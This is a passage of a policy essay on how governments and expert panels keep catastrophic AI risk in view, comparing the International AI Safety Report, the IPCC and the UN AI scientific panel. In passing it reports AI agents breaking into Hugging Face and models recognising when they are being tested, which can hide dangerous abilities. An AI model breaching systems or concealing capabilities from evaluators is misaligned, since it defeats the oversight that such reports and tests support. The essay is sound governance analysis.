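More European cities have a dedicated plan for adapting to climate change than include adaptation in other plans, even though it seems a natural subject for mainstreaming, since floods and heat affect housing, roads and hospitals. *Dedicated versus mainstreaming approaches in local climate plans in Europe* (Reckien, Salvia and colleagues, 2019) classified the climate plans of 885 cities in the 28 countries then in the EU. For adaptation, 26 per cent of the cities had a dedicated plan and 10 per cent had included it in other plans. For cutting emissions, the figures were 66 and 9 per cent. Putting climate into broad, cross-sector plans took local authorities a lot of effort that did not necessarily lead to action, and Reckien and colleagues were sceptical of cities that had only a general sustainability or resilience strategy.

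They recommended a "dual track", with a dedicated plan either alongside a mainstreamed one or before it. Their own data cover which plans cities wrote but not how well cities coped with floods, so the advice also rests on other research. They cite work on Dutch cities suggesting that a dedicated plan brings its own money and clear goals and so starts faster, while mainstreaming depends on individual officials to push the subject in other departments. A Norwegian study they cite found that municipalities working across all sectors moved more slowly than those working sector by sector, but perhaps with more lasting results.

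### Expertise, remedies and allies

Giving staff a handbook does not make them specialists. British aid staff had a gender manual that evaluators called excellent, but those interviewed were unfamiliar with it. Judging whether a language model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon is much harder than applying a gender checklist, and few people can do it. The results are also dangerous, because a detailed account of which steps a model made easier would help the next person who tried. These are good reasons to keep the testing in one unit, but weaker reasons to keep everything else there, since a hospital can prepare for an epidemic without seeing the test results. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the unit's work is poor.

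Catastrophic risks and other AI harms can share some remedies, but they need separate tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the missing safeguards were ones that also protect against ordinary hacking, such as secure test environments and prompt disclosure. The European Commission used the same powers to send AI companies its first binding questions about safety and copyright. A regulator would waste money by building two reporting systems or two sets of legal powers. But an audit of hiring software for racial bias does not show whether the same company's model can design a pathogen.

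Supporters of mainstreaming have a better case on winning allies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper has links to advocacy groups, whose job is to find messages that work, but its account fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. Legitimacy is a separate problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says that wealthy parties in the global North favour the existential framing, and points to harms poorer countries already suffer, such as disinformation in Kenya. It does not dismiss existential risk, but it questions ranking it first.

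However, allies who join a coalition because of jobs will want it to work on jobs, and if they outnumber the founders they will eventually get their way. A separate track with a narrow mandate can accept their support without moving its staff onto their issues. It can also partly answer the complaint about legitimacy if poorer countries help choose its priorities and it shares its warnings with governments that cannot test models themselves.

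### A protected core with duties around it

Most of this evidence favours combining the two approaches. For AI, a core unit would have its own budget, specialists, and access to developers' models and to classified information. Other departments would have specific duties where their work involves catastrophic risk. The health ministry would plan for engineered outbreaks, and the agency that protects power stations would plan for attacks by AI agents. The core unit would set the tests and pass on warnings, and the departments would have to act on them or explain in writing why not.

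That last duty matters most. The gender offices of the 1970s and 1980s often had a broad mandate to influence everyone else, but USAID's had little money and no means of making anyone respond, so it could only encourage. A hybrid without such powers has the weaknesses of both arrangements, because departments can easily ignore the unit and still say that the subject is its responsibility. The list of duties also has to be short. Education and health were the sectors where gender policies took hold, and Risby and Todd suggested starting there and adding others later. By the same reasoning, a government should begin with biosecurity and cybersecurity officials and leave out the ministry of culture.

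Pure ring-fencing works better when a few companies create most of the danger and a few specialists can assess it, as with testing frontier models before release. It also suits periods when politicians are alarmed but likely to lose interest, because they can fund a unit while they still care. Mainstreaming works better when the remedy lies in many ordinary decisions, such as how hospitals store supplies or how ministries buy software, and when senior managers will check for years whether staff comply. Without that checking, the record of gender mainstreaming suggests the duties will fade, probably before anyone outside notices.

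The order in which a government adopts the two approaches also matters. If it begins by placing duties on every department, it has no specialists to write those duties or check the results. Starting with a core unit lets it add duties as it learns which departments matter, much as Reckien and colleagues advise cities to do. The drawback is that the unit's early work may reach nobody who can use it, and some dangers will fall in departments that have not yet been told to look for them.

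## How has the International AI Safety Report kept to the risks of general-purpose AI?

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how to manage the danger. Independent experts write it, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work since it began. They published an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. They also published two short Key Updates in autumn 2025.

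The report is an example of ring-fencing because experts write it, not the governments that receive it at their summits. When the Paris and New Delhi signatories left severe risks out of their declarations, the report still had whole sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But in the 2025 edition the environment took up slightly more pages than loss of control, and the writers reversed that only by cutting several subjects in 2026.

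### Who holds the pen

The report's mandate dates from 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records that the countries represented there backed a report with a "narrowly defined scope", covering the latest research on frontier models. The report was to summarise existing work and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. The UK commissioned Bengio and provided the secretariat, the staff who run the process. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea.

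Governments have much less control over this report than over the climate panel's summaries, which their delegates approve line by line. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the Chair the final decision on the scope, writers and wording. Each government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the Chair decides. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

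A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel then read a full draft, as did companies, civil society groups and a group of senior researchers. The writers adopted the comments they thought right. The "over 100 experts" mentioned in the cover material therefore include many people who advised or commented but did not write.

Bengio kept companies from reviewing the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but later invited them to review because they do much of the research on risk. By 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were all commenting on an assessment of their own products. They had no vote on the text, but readers cannot see which of their comments the writers accepted.

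One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to dissent in the interim report. He thought its tone "excessively negative" and feared that this would weaken its effect on policymakers. He also wanted the next edition to cover effects on education and democracy, and human rights assessments before developers release a system. If the text had been negotiated, his objection might have softened the wording on loss of control. Instead, it appears in a few lines near the back, and the main text is unchanged. The same rule also let the Chair set aside a reasonable request, and the 2025 edition has no section on human rights assessments.

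*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the UN, including one who worked at the US Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed the same nominating countries and bodies except the United States. If the panel had needed unanimity, a departing government could have held up the text or demanded changes before it left. The report lost no chapters, but the US absence still matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there, and US officials now have less reason to treat the findings as partly their own.

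All of this depends heavily on the Chair and on the UK government's willingness not to interfere. The Chair's published powers formally covered only the interim report and the 2025 edition, and the government said it would review the rules before any further reports. The 2026 edition states that its writers again had full discretion. But a different Chair could choose a different scope, and the rules don't require the Chair to care about loss of control.

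### Limits on the kind of AI, not the kind of harm

The report kept to general-purpose AI from the beginning. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) limited its scope this way because the team had only a few months, and because this kind of AI was advancing fastest while its risks were less studied. It left out *narrow AI*, which performs one task or a few similar ones, although such systems can cause car crashes or give bad medical advice. It also left out autonomous weapons, which governments discuss elsewhere. Within general-purpose AI, it covered systems at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, which comes close to the frontier AI named in the mandate.

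However, restricting the report to general-purpose AI did little to limit the kinds of harm it covered. A large language model uses electricity, learns from copyrighted books and repeats stereotypes, so the environment, copyright and bias all fell within a scope that governments had called narrow. Only three of the interim report's 13 sections on separate risks dealt with cyberattacks, dangerous science or loss of control. The criticism that the report is too broad to keep attention on catastrophic risk has some merit for this period.

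The ban on recommendations also protected the report by giving governments less reason to fight its findings. A government that dislikes a finding about biological weapons, for example, does not also have to fight a proposal to regulate its companies. That probably made it easier for China, the EU and, at first, the United States to nominate people to the same panel. The drawback is that ministers can welcome the report without accepting or rejecting anything in particular.

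### What entered, left and moved

The International AI Safety Report has sorted risks into the same categories throughout. *Malicious use* means using AI to do harm, and *malfunctions* are unintended harms, including loss of control. *Systemic risks*, such as effects on jobs, come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. In the EU's AI Act, the term instead refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models.

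The table shows roughly how much space each category received, based on the page numbers in the contents lists. It leaves out two sections that cut across the categories, one in the interim report on factors that worsen many risks and one in the 2025 edition on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify.

| Part of the risk chapter | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
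|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 6 pages (27%) | 26 pages (30%) | 26 pages (51%) |
| Malfunctions | 7 pages (32%) | 22 pages (25%) | 13 pages (25%) |
| Loss of control (within malfunctions) | 3 pages | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Systemic risks | 9 pages (41%) | 39 pages (45%) | 12 pages (24%) |
| Total | 22 pages | 87 pages | 51 pages |
| Separate risks covered | 13 | 13 | 8 |

The list of risks hardly changed between the interim report and the 2025 edition, but systemic risks gained the most space. As Bengio had promised, the 2025 edition covered more on the environment and on the "AI divide", the gap between countries that can develop and benefit from AI and those that cannot. The environment section grew from about one page to 11, one more than the section on loss of control. The report's broadest edition therefore went to the Paris summit, whose host was also broadening the agenda.

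The 2026 edition dropped the separate sections on bias, the AI divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. It still covered effects on jobs, but in about five pages instead of nine. It added one subject, risks to human autonomy, which covers people who rely on AI so much that their critical thinking suffers and users of companion apps who become lonelier. It also moved open-weight models from the risk chapter to the chapter on managing risk, and added a section there on helping societies absorb and recover from shocks.

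After the cut, the share of pages on catastrophic risk rose by almost half, although the number fell slightly. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control together took up 26 of the 87 pages in 2025 (30 per cent) and 22 of 51 in 2026 (43 per cent). A page may hold more text in one edition than in the other, so the shares are more reliable than the totals. By the earlier reasoning about share and amount, the cut probably helped ministers more than specialists.

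### The case for "emerging risks"

The 2026 edition focuses on *emerging risks*, which Bengio and colleagues define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". One reason they give is that policymakers face an *evidence dilemma*, in which acting early may mean adopting measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst where scientists know least, so a careful review helps most there. Bengio and colleagues also cite the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories had singled out risks at the frontier, and say they wanted to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a wider remit.

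The definition does not explain the actual list very well. The International AI Safety Report describes harm from AI-generated fakes, such as sexual images of people who never consented, as well documented, yet it kept that section and dropped the one on bias, which is also well documented. Job losses and loneliness depend more on how many people use AI than on what the best model can do. A criterion of uncertainty would have excluded the fakes, and a criterion of closeness to the frontier would make the autonomy section hard to justify. The team may have used a looser criterion and kept subjects on which the evidence was changing quickly. That is sensible, but it gives the next Chair plenty of room to bring other subjects back.

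People whom AI already harms could easily object to the cut. A woman whom a biased system treats unfairly still has as strong a claim on governments even though researchers have understood the problem for years. The writers answer that others cover these subjects, and leaving them out is reasonable only if that is true. The UN panel does cover some of them. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's preliminary report covers seven domains, including economic and environmental effects, human rights and child safety. But it came out in July 2026, five months after the writers had dropped their sections, and none of its seven headings names bias, privacy or copyright, although the human rights part could include the first two.

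The loss of the separate section on market concentration is more awkward, because some people regard concentrated power as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Power centralisation came second in the Delphi survey described earlier. Bengio seems to share the concern. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told the AI news site Transformer that AI could help create monopolies or help politicians tighten their grip on power, and that such issues get too little attention. The same month, his team published an edition without a separate section on market concentration.

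### Keeping up between editions

A yearly report on a fast-moving technology is partly out of date by the time it appears. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released results showing that a new model, o3, did far better than earlier models on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. In a note under his own name, Bengio reported the results, warned readers that the risk assessments predated them, and said that nobody yet knew how the model performed on real work.

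The Key Updates made that kind of correction routine. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared in October and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and another update followed in November. The writers explained in Transformer that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The updates are also useful as a safeguard because they are too short to cover 13 subjects, so the writers have to choose what has changed most.

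Even so, the 2026 edition could not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because it draws on evidence published before December 2025. Updates to the report are not timed to a summit, so fewer ministers may read them.

The regular editions let a reader follow one danger over time, which is perhaps the best argument for a fixed scope. The May 2024 edition reported no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber operations. The February 2026 edition reported that in one competition an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked attackers were using such systems.

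The report's assessment of biological weapons changed in a similar way. The interim report found no strong evidence that current systems helped people make such weapons. The 2026 edition says several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make them. The assessment of loss of control changed less. Both editions judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but the 2026 edition added that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, which can hide a dangerous ability. The series does not allow the same comparison for bias or energy use after 2025.

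### What governments have done with it

Much of the visible evidence of the report's influence concerns its distribution. The UK government published the 2025 summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* presents the latest edition to the public and names Australia's panel member. These steps show that officials know about the report, but not that it changed any of their decisions.

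The summit texts offer a better test, and the results are mostly discouraging. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report promised that the findings would inform discussions in New Delhi. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword praising tests of models and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tied safety to fair access to computing power. But the declaration of the summit that his government hosted later that month did not cover dangerous capabilities. Governments may have used the report in private talks, and Bengio had told Transformer that he expected informal coordination and no treaties.

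Seoul is the most promising case. Ministers received the interim report at the meeting where they adopted specific wording on biological weapons and human oversight. But the ministers cannot simply have been repeating the experts, who had found the evidence on biological weapons weak. They may have been responding to the same worries that led governments to commission the report.

The report's influence on legislation is harder to trace because the report makes no recommendations that lawmakers could copy into law. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn companies' voluntary practices into legal duties, but this does not show that the lawmakers had read an earlier edition.

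The clearest echo of the report is in the UN panel's preliminary report, which describes how policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is very close to the evidence dilemma in the 2026 edition. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the idea may have come from him rather than from the document. Either way, the two bodies are less independent of each other than their separate mandates suggest.

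### Will there be a third edition?

The Bletchley governments wanted to sustain a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which implies a series of reports, but they concretely promised only a report before the next summit. The 2024 rules asked the secretariat to explore options for later years. The fullest commitment came with the first full edition. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), officials said the UK had agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a suitable long-term international home. They also said Bengio would stay as Chair for 2025.

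That undertaking does not specify a later edition, a budget or a date for the move to a new home, and neither do the founding statement or the 2024 rules. The UK also said that the report's website would publish "future reports", so it evidently expected more than one. A third edition is therefore plausible, but these documents do not require anyone to commission or fund it. When the 2026 edition appeared, the secretariat was still in Britain's AI Security Institute, with a small team at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works.

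British support was useful at the start because one willing sponsor could act within months, while an international body would have had to negotiate a budget. It now leaves the report vulnerable to changes in British politics. The minister's foreword to the 2026 edition emphasizes prosperity, growth and AI adoption, and the government could lose interest in funding a report on AI risks even if it had no objection to the content. Moving the report to a permanent international body would spread that risk, but the new hosts might ask in return for a say over its scope, which governments don't have under the present arrangement.

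Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. If the next edition takes as long and is to reach ministers before the Geneva summit in June 2027, planning had to start by the middle of 2026.

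## What does the IPCC show about standing scientific panels that answer to governments?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a permanent body that reviews climate research for its member governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it had 195 member countries in 2024. It has finished six full assessments, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2023. People who call for an "IPCC for AI" usually want a similar panel with wide membership and a permanent secretariat, so that each new report doesn't depend on one willing sponsor.

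Governments choose the subjects of the IPCC's reports and approve the wording of the summaries that ministers read. As with catastrophic AI risk, the IPCC also has to deal with worst-case effects that are uncertain, hard to model and less likely than milder ones. Researchers have counted how often its reports discuss these effects, but they disagree about what the counts mean.

### How the panel works

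Member governments elect a bureau of climate experts to lead each assessment cycle, which typically takes five to seven years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). Three working groups write separate reports on the physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways to cut emissions, and a synthesis report then combines them. The authors are volunteer experts, as the IPCC notes. They assess published research rather than conduct new studies. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last.

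Governments then *accept* the long report as a whole. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance signifies that the report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. Governments *approve* the summary for policymakers line by line, and every government has to agree. After acceptance, the authors may change the long report only to correct minor errors or make it consistent with the summary, and the IPCC lists the consistency changes in writing.

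The summary receives this scrutiny because it is the part people read. *The Politics of Approval* describes how its sentences and figures pass into ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations. A government whose delegates approved a sentence about rising seas can't easily dismiss it later as alarmist, and negotiators can start from a shared text without each bringing their own scientists. No government approved the wording of the International AI Safety Report, so the United States had no earlier agreement to break when it dropped off the list of nominating countries in 2026.

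However, approval does not oblige a government to act, and a new government can reject what its predecessor agreed to. Member governments also control the panel's procedures, which they adopted in 1999 and amended at seven sessions between 2003 and 2013 (IPCC 2013). Another review was on the agenda in Bangkok in March 2026 (IPCC 2026).

### What delegates cut in Berlin

The best-documented case of governments removing content during approval is the summary of the 2014 report on cutting emissions. Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin that April, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft summary included graphs of emission trends for groups of countries. Developing countries objected that these would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden of climate action, Dialogue Earth reported. Delegates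 deleted the graphs from the summary, but the full report kept them. Dialogue Earth described similar interventions by rich countries, including the United States.

The choice of groups matters because accurate charts can suggest different culprits. Asia stands out in a chart of recent emissions growth, while Europe and North America stand out in a chart of total emissions since the industrial revolution. Each chart suits one side in a negotiation about who should pay.

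That July, three papers in *Science* by people who had worked on the report discussed the dispute. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, reported their argument that the summary had left out country data for political reasons. *Science* also printed a deleted chart, which showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from Asia. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, examined how the display of data can favour one side. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, attributed the problem to the way facts and values become entangled and thought better procedures would not solve it. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he said the authors had tried to be explicit about their assumptions and that this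 "came under attack in Berlin".

The delegates kept the finding out of the 33 pages that a minister might read, but anyone could still look it up in the full report or in *Science*. There was a similar case in 2023, when the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the summary of the sixth assessment, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

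An AI panel with the same rule would probably face the same problem quickly. If its report included a chart of the models that give real help with biological weapons, grouped by the developer's country, the United States and China would probably have the most entries, and either country's delegates could veto the chart.

### Do the reports neglect the worst outcomes?

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, compared how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how likely that level is. They counted every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in the fifth assessment's working group reports and the special reports published up to 2020. They took the probabilities from published estimates for different atmospheric concentrations of carbon dioxide. At 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted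 for just over 10 per cent of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10 per cent but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the mentions.

How badly these figures reflect on the IPCC depends on the assumed concentration. Jehn and colleagues expected about 550 parts per million if governments carried out their stated policies. They report that at this level the mentions roughly match the probabilities if the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C is left out. With that report included, they match only at about 450 parts per million. Much of the gap on the stated-policies path therefore comes from one report that governments had requested.

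The count is also crude. Many mentions of higher temperatures refer to something other than global warming, such as local heat in the Arctic or past climates, so the reports may discuss extreme warming even less than the count suggests. But a report can also mention 1.5 °C many times simply because it is a policy target. A follow-up by Jehn's group, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), found that the first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C, while the fifth and sixth gave considerably more to warming below 2 °C.

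Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The most extreme scenarios made up about half of all scenario mentions in the fifth and sixth assessments' reports on impacts, although many researchers now consider them implausible. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophe, but feared that more emphasis on it would leave less attention for more likely futures. They also warned that exaggerated fears can be used to justify cruelty, as when predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation.

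Burgess and colleagues were replying to *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Kemp, Xu and colleagues had called for research on whether climate change could cause societal collapse or human extinction. Kemp and colleagues pointed out that none of the IPCC's 14 special reports had dealt with extreme or catastrophic climate change, and asked for one that did. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), they answered that a high-emissions scenario is not an assessment of catastrophe, because it leaves out how societies would respond. They described five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and people's reactions. If each layer independently had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five would do so is 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent, which leaves a risk of about 5 per cent. The 99 per cent is an illustration, and the layers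 are not really independent, but the calculation shows how small risks at each layer can combine into a sizeable one.

The IPCC does report extensively on what very high emissions would do, but a study can assume such emissions and still estimate only the loss of wheat yields, for example, and not whether the shortage would lead to famine or war. On this point the evidence favours Kemp and colleagues, who cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health in which only 189, or 9 per cent, had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health impacts or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. The IPCC can't easily fill such a gap because, as it stresses, it runs no models and assesses only what others publish.

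Some of the caution may come from the scientists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, proposed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and moderation. They cited predictions about Arctic ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet, and studies showing that IPCC assessments had under-predicted some key features of warming. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, countered that the examples showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, and that the idea lets people dismiss any scientist who disputes an exciting doomsday theory.

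The evidence for the hypothesis comes from selected cases, so it can't show how large the bias is. For AI it hardly matters which explanation is right, because a preference for numbers would also put loss of control at a disadvantage, as researchers have few numbers for it. Denying governments control of the text, as the rules of Bengio's report do, would not change the writers' own habits, although the one dissent in his interim report was that its tone was too negative.

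In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) accepted the need for research on catastrophe but raised a different worry, that the proposed agenda might make climate change look unsolvable and so discourage action.

### The report that governments asked for

The 2018 special report on 1.5 °C shows that governments can also use their control to protect a subject. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, they invited the IPCC to write it, and the panel agreed in 2016. The question was narrow and came from the treaty body that needed the answer. In October 2018, even delegates who might have preferred a milder text approved the summary, which concluded that limiting warming to 1.5 °C was possible but required "unprecedented" transitions in all aspects of society. Kemp and colleagues credit the report with prompting new research and rousing public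 concern.

However, the governments had asked about a goal they had just adopted. At a meeting in Istanbul in January 2024, they declined to commission a report on a more catastrophic risk, tipping points, which are levels of warming beyond which changes such as the loss of an ice sheet may become irreversible. Members had suggested 28 topics, and tipping points were among the three with the most support, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*. *Climate Endgame* had proposed widening the tipping points report to cover catastrophe in general. The delegates kept only a special report on cities, which they had agreed on years earlier.

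The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, explained that several governments wanted guidance on how to act, whereas a report on tipping points would have given them "yet another reason for acting urgently". They also wanted the main reports in time for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, and another special report would have competed with those for authors' time. These reasons are sensible and hard to argue against. Tipping points lost their place on the agenda without anyone having to oppose them, as catastrophic risk did at the AI summits.

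### What could an "IPCC for AI" copy?

The IPCC's timetable is the part of its model least suited to AI. The table applies the IPCC's usual production times, as given by Carbon Brief, to a hypothetical request made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

| Product | Time needed | Would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC special report | 3 to 3.5 years | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| IPCC working group report | About 4 years | November 2027 |
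| Full IPCC assessment with synthesis | At least 4.5 years | May 2028 or later |
| Interim report by Bengio's team (actual) | About 6 months | May 2024 |

Even the special report would have come out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would have had to cover three years of change in a single text. Any one member could also have slowed it down. In Istanbul, most governments wanted the main climate reports finished by 2028, but a few blocked a decision. A person at the meeting identified them as Saudi Arabia, China and India. China argued that scientists from developing countries needed enough time to contribute. That is a fair concern, but an AI panel that gave everyone enough time would mostly describe models that developers had already replaced.

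Line-by-line approval is the next thing to leave out, at least at first. It is worth the effort when governments need a common text to negotiate from, and the climate panel had a treaty to serve, but there is no such treaty for AI. If governments adopt the framework for managing AI risks that Guterres requested in Bridgetown, they may want findings that none of them can disown, which would make approval more useful.

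A panel could instead borrow the IPCC's weaker step, acceptance, in which governments agree that a report is balanced without editing it. This would give the findings some official standing. The panel would still need a rule for disagreement, because a government that disliked the chapter on loss of control could reject the whole report. Bengio's team already has a usable rule, which is to print the objection and leave the text unchanged.

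The IPCC's two-level structure is also worth copying. Delegates in Berlin could edit only the summary, so the graphs they deleted stayed in the full report. Any AI panel that lets governments shape a short summary should not let them edit the chapters, and it should publish whatever they cut from the summary.

The IPCC's special report is also worth copying, with one change. In Istanbul, governments had to agree on the programme, which favoured subjects useful to everyone. If a minority of members, say a quarter, could commission a short report on a specific danger, a panel could examine loss of control even when most governments preferred reports about jobs. Other members might complain that a few rich countries were setting the agenda, so the same right would have to cover their subjects too, and the panel would need to limit requests to protect its authors' time.

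Evidence would remain a problem under any of these rules. The IPCC works from published research, but much of what is known about dangerous AI capabilities comes from tests that developers run on their own models, and some of the results are too dangerous to publish. A panel that relied on published research could miss the most serious findings. It would need access to unpublished results to avoid this, and governments would then have to trust conclusions that their own scientists could not fully check.

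## Has the UN scientific panel on AI kept catastrophic risk in view?

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. Nearly every government is a member of both the General Assembly and the IPCC, but governments do not edit the panel's reports.

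The panel's mandate covers almost everything about AI outside the military but does not mention mass-casualty misuse or loss of control. Catastrophic risk has stayed in view because the panel's members chose to write about it. In July they warned about it strongly but briefly. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they made loss of control the subject of their first *thematic brief*, a short report on a single issue.

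### A broad mandate with one hard limit

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the panel's rules. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

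Each year the members must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. They can also publish thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary. This may be the part of the mandate most useful for addressing catastrophic risk, since no government has to agree to the subject. IPCC authors, by contrast, could not write a special report on tipping points once governments had declined to commission one.

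At the launch of the preliminary report, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Ressa said that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. But the members came close to giving advice when they called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists.

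The only hard limit on the panel is that it may not assess military AI, and negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts. In the second revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had promised to create the panel. The third revision applied the phrase to the resolution itself. The fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended it to the panel's activities, and the final text kept that wording.

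In section 4.2 of its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put military AI, autonomous weapons, and malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate. The exclusion of military uses appears in the preamble but not in the paragraph that sets out the panel's tasks, so members could have argued for a lenient reading, but they took a strict one.

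On this reading, the panel may study a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, but not an army laboratory that uses the same chatbot to do the same. It can still assess what the model can do, because that does not depend on who is using it. But it cannot fully estimate the danger if it must leave out governments, which have more money and better laboratories than any terrorist group. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as a militia that a state has armed.

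The limit may have been necessary to reach agreement. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, which would have been harder if the panel had been free to examine members' armed forces.

### The members and the vote

The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the 40 appointees came from more than 2,600 candidates. The members represent 37 nationalities, with two people each from China, Germany and the United States. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution excludes UN employees but not employees of AI companies, and one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind.

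The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one on the appointments. Newsday reported that 117 of the 193 member states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, alleging ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

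In the UN's account of the debate, no delegate asked the panel to concentrate on catastrophic risk. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to heed developing countries. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, spoke about independence and asked the members to publish their working procedures. If delegates had chosen the subjects of the first report, they would probably not have given loss of control a high priority.

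The panel can't simply ignore these wishes. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. A panel that wrote only about frontier models might keep its scientific standing and still lose the votes it needs to continue.

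### What the July report gave to the worst outcomes

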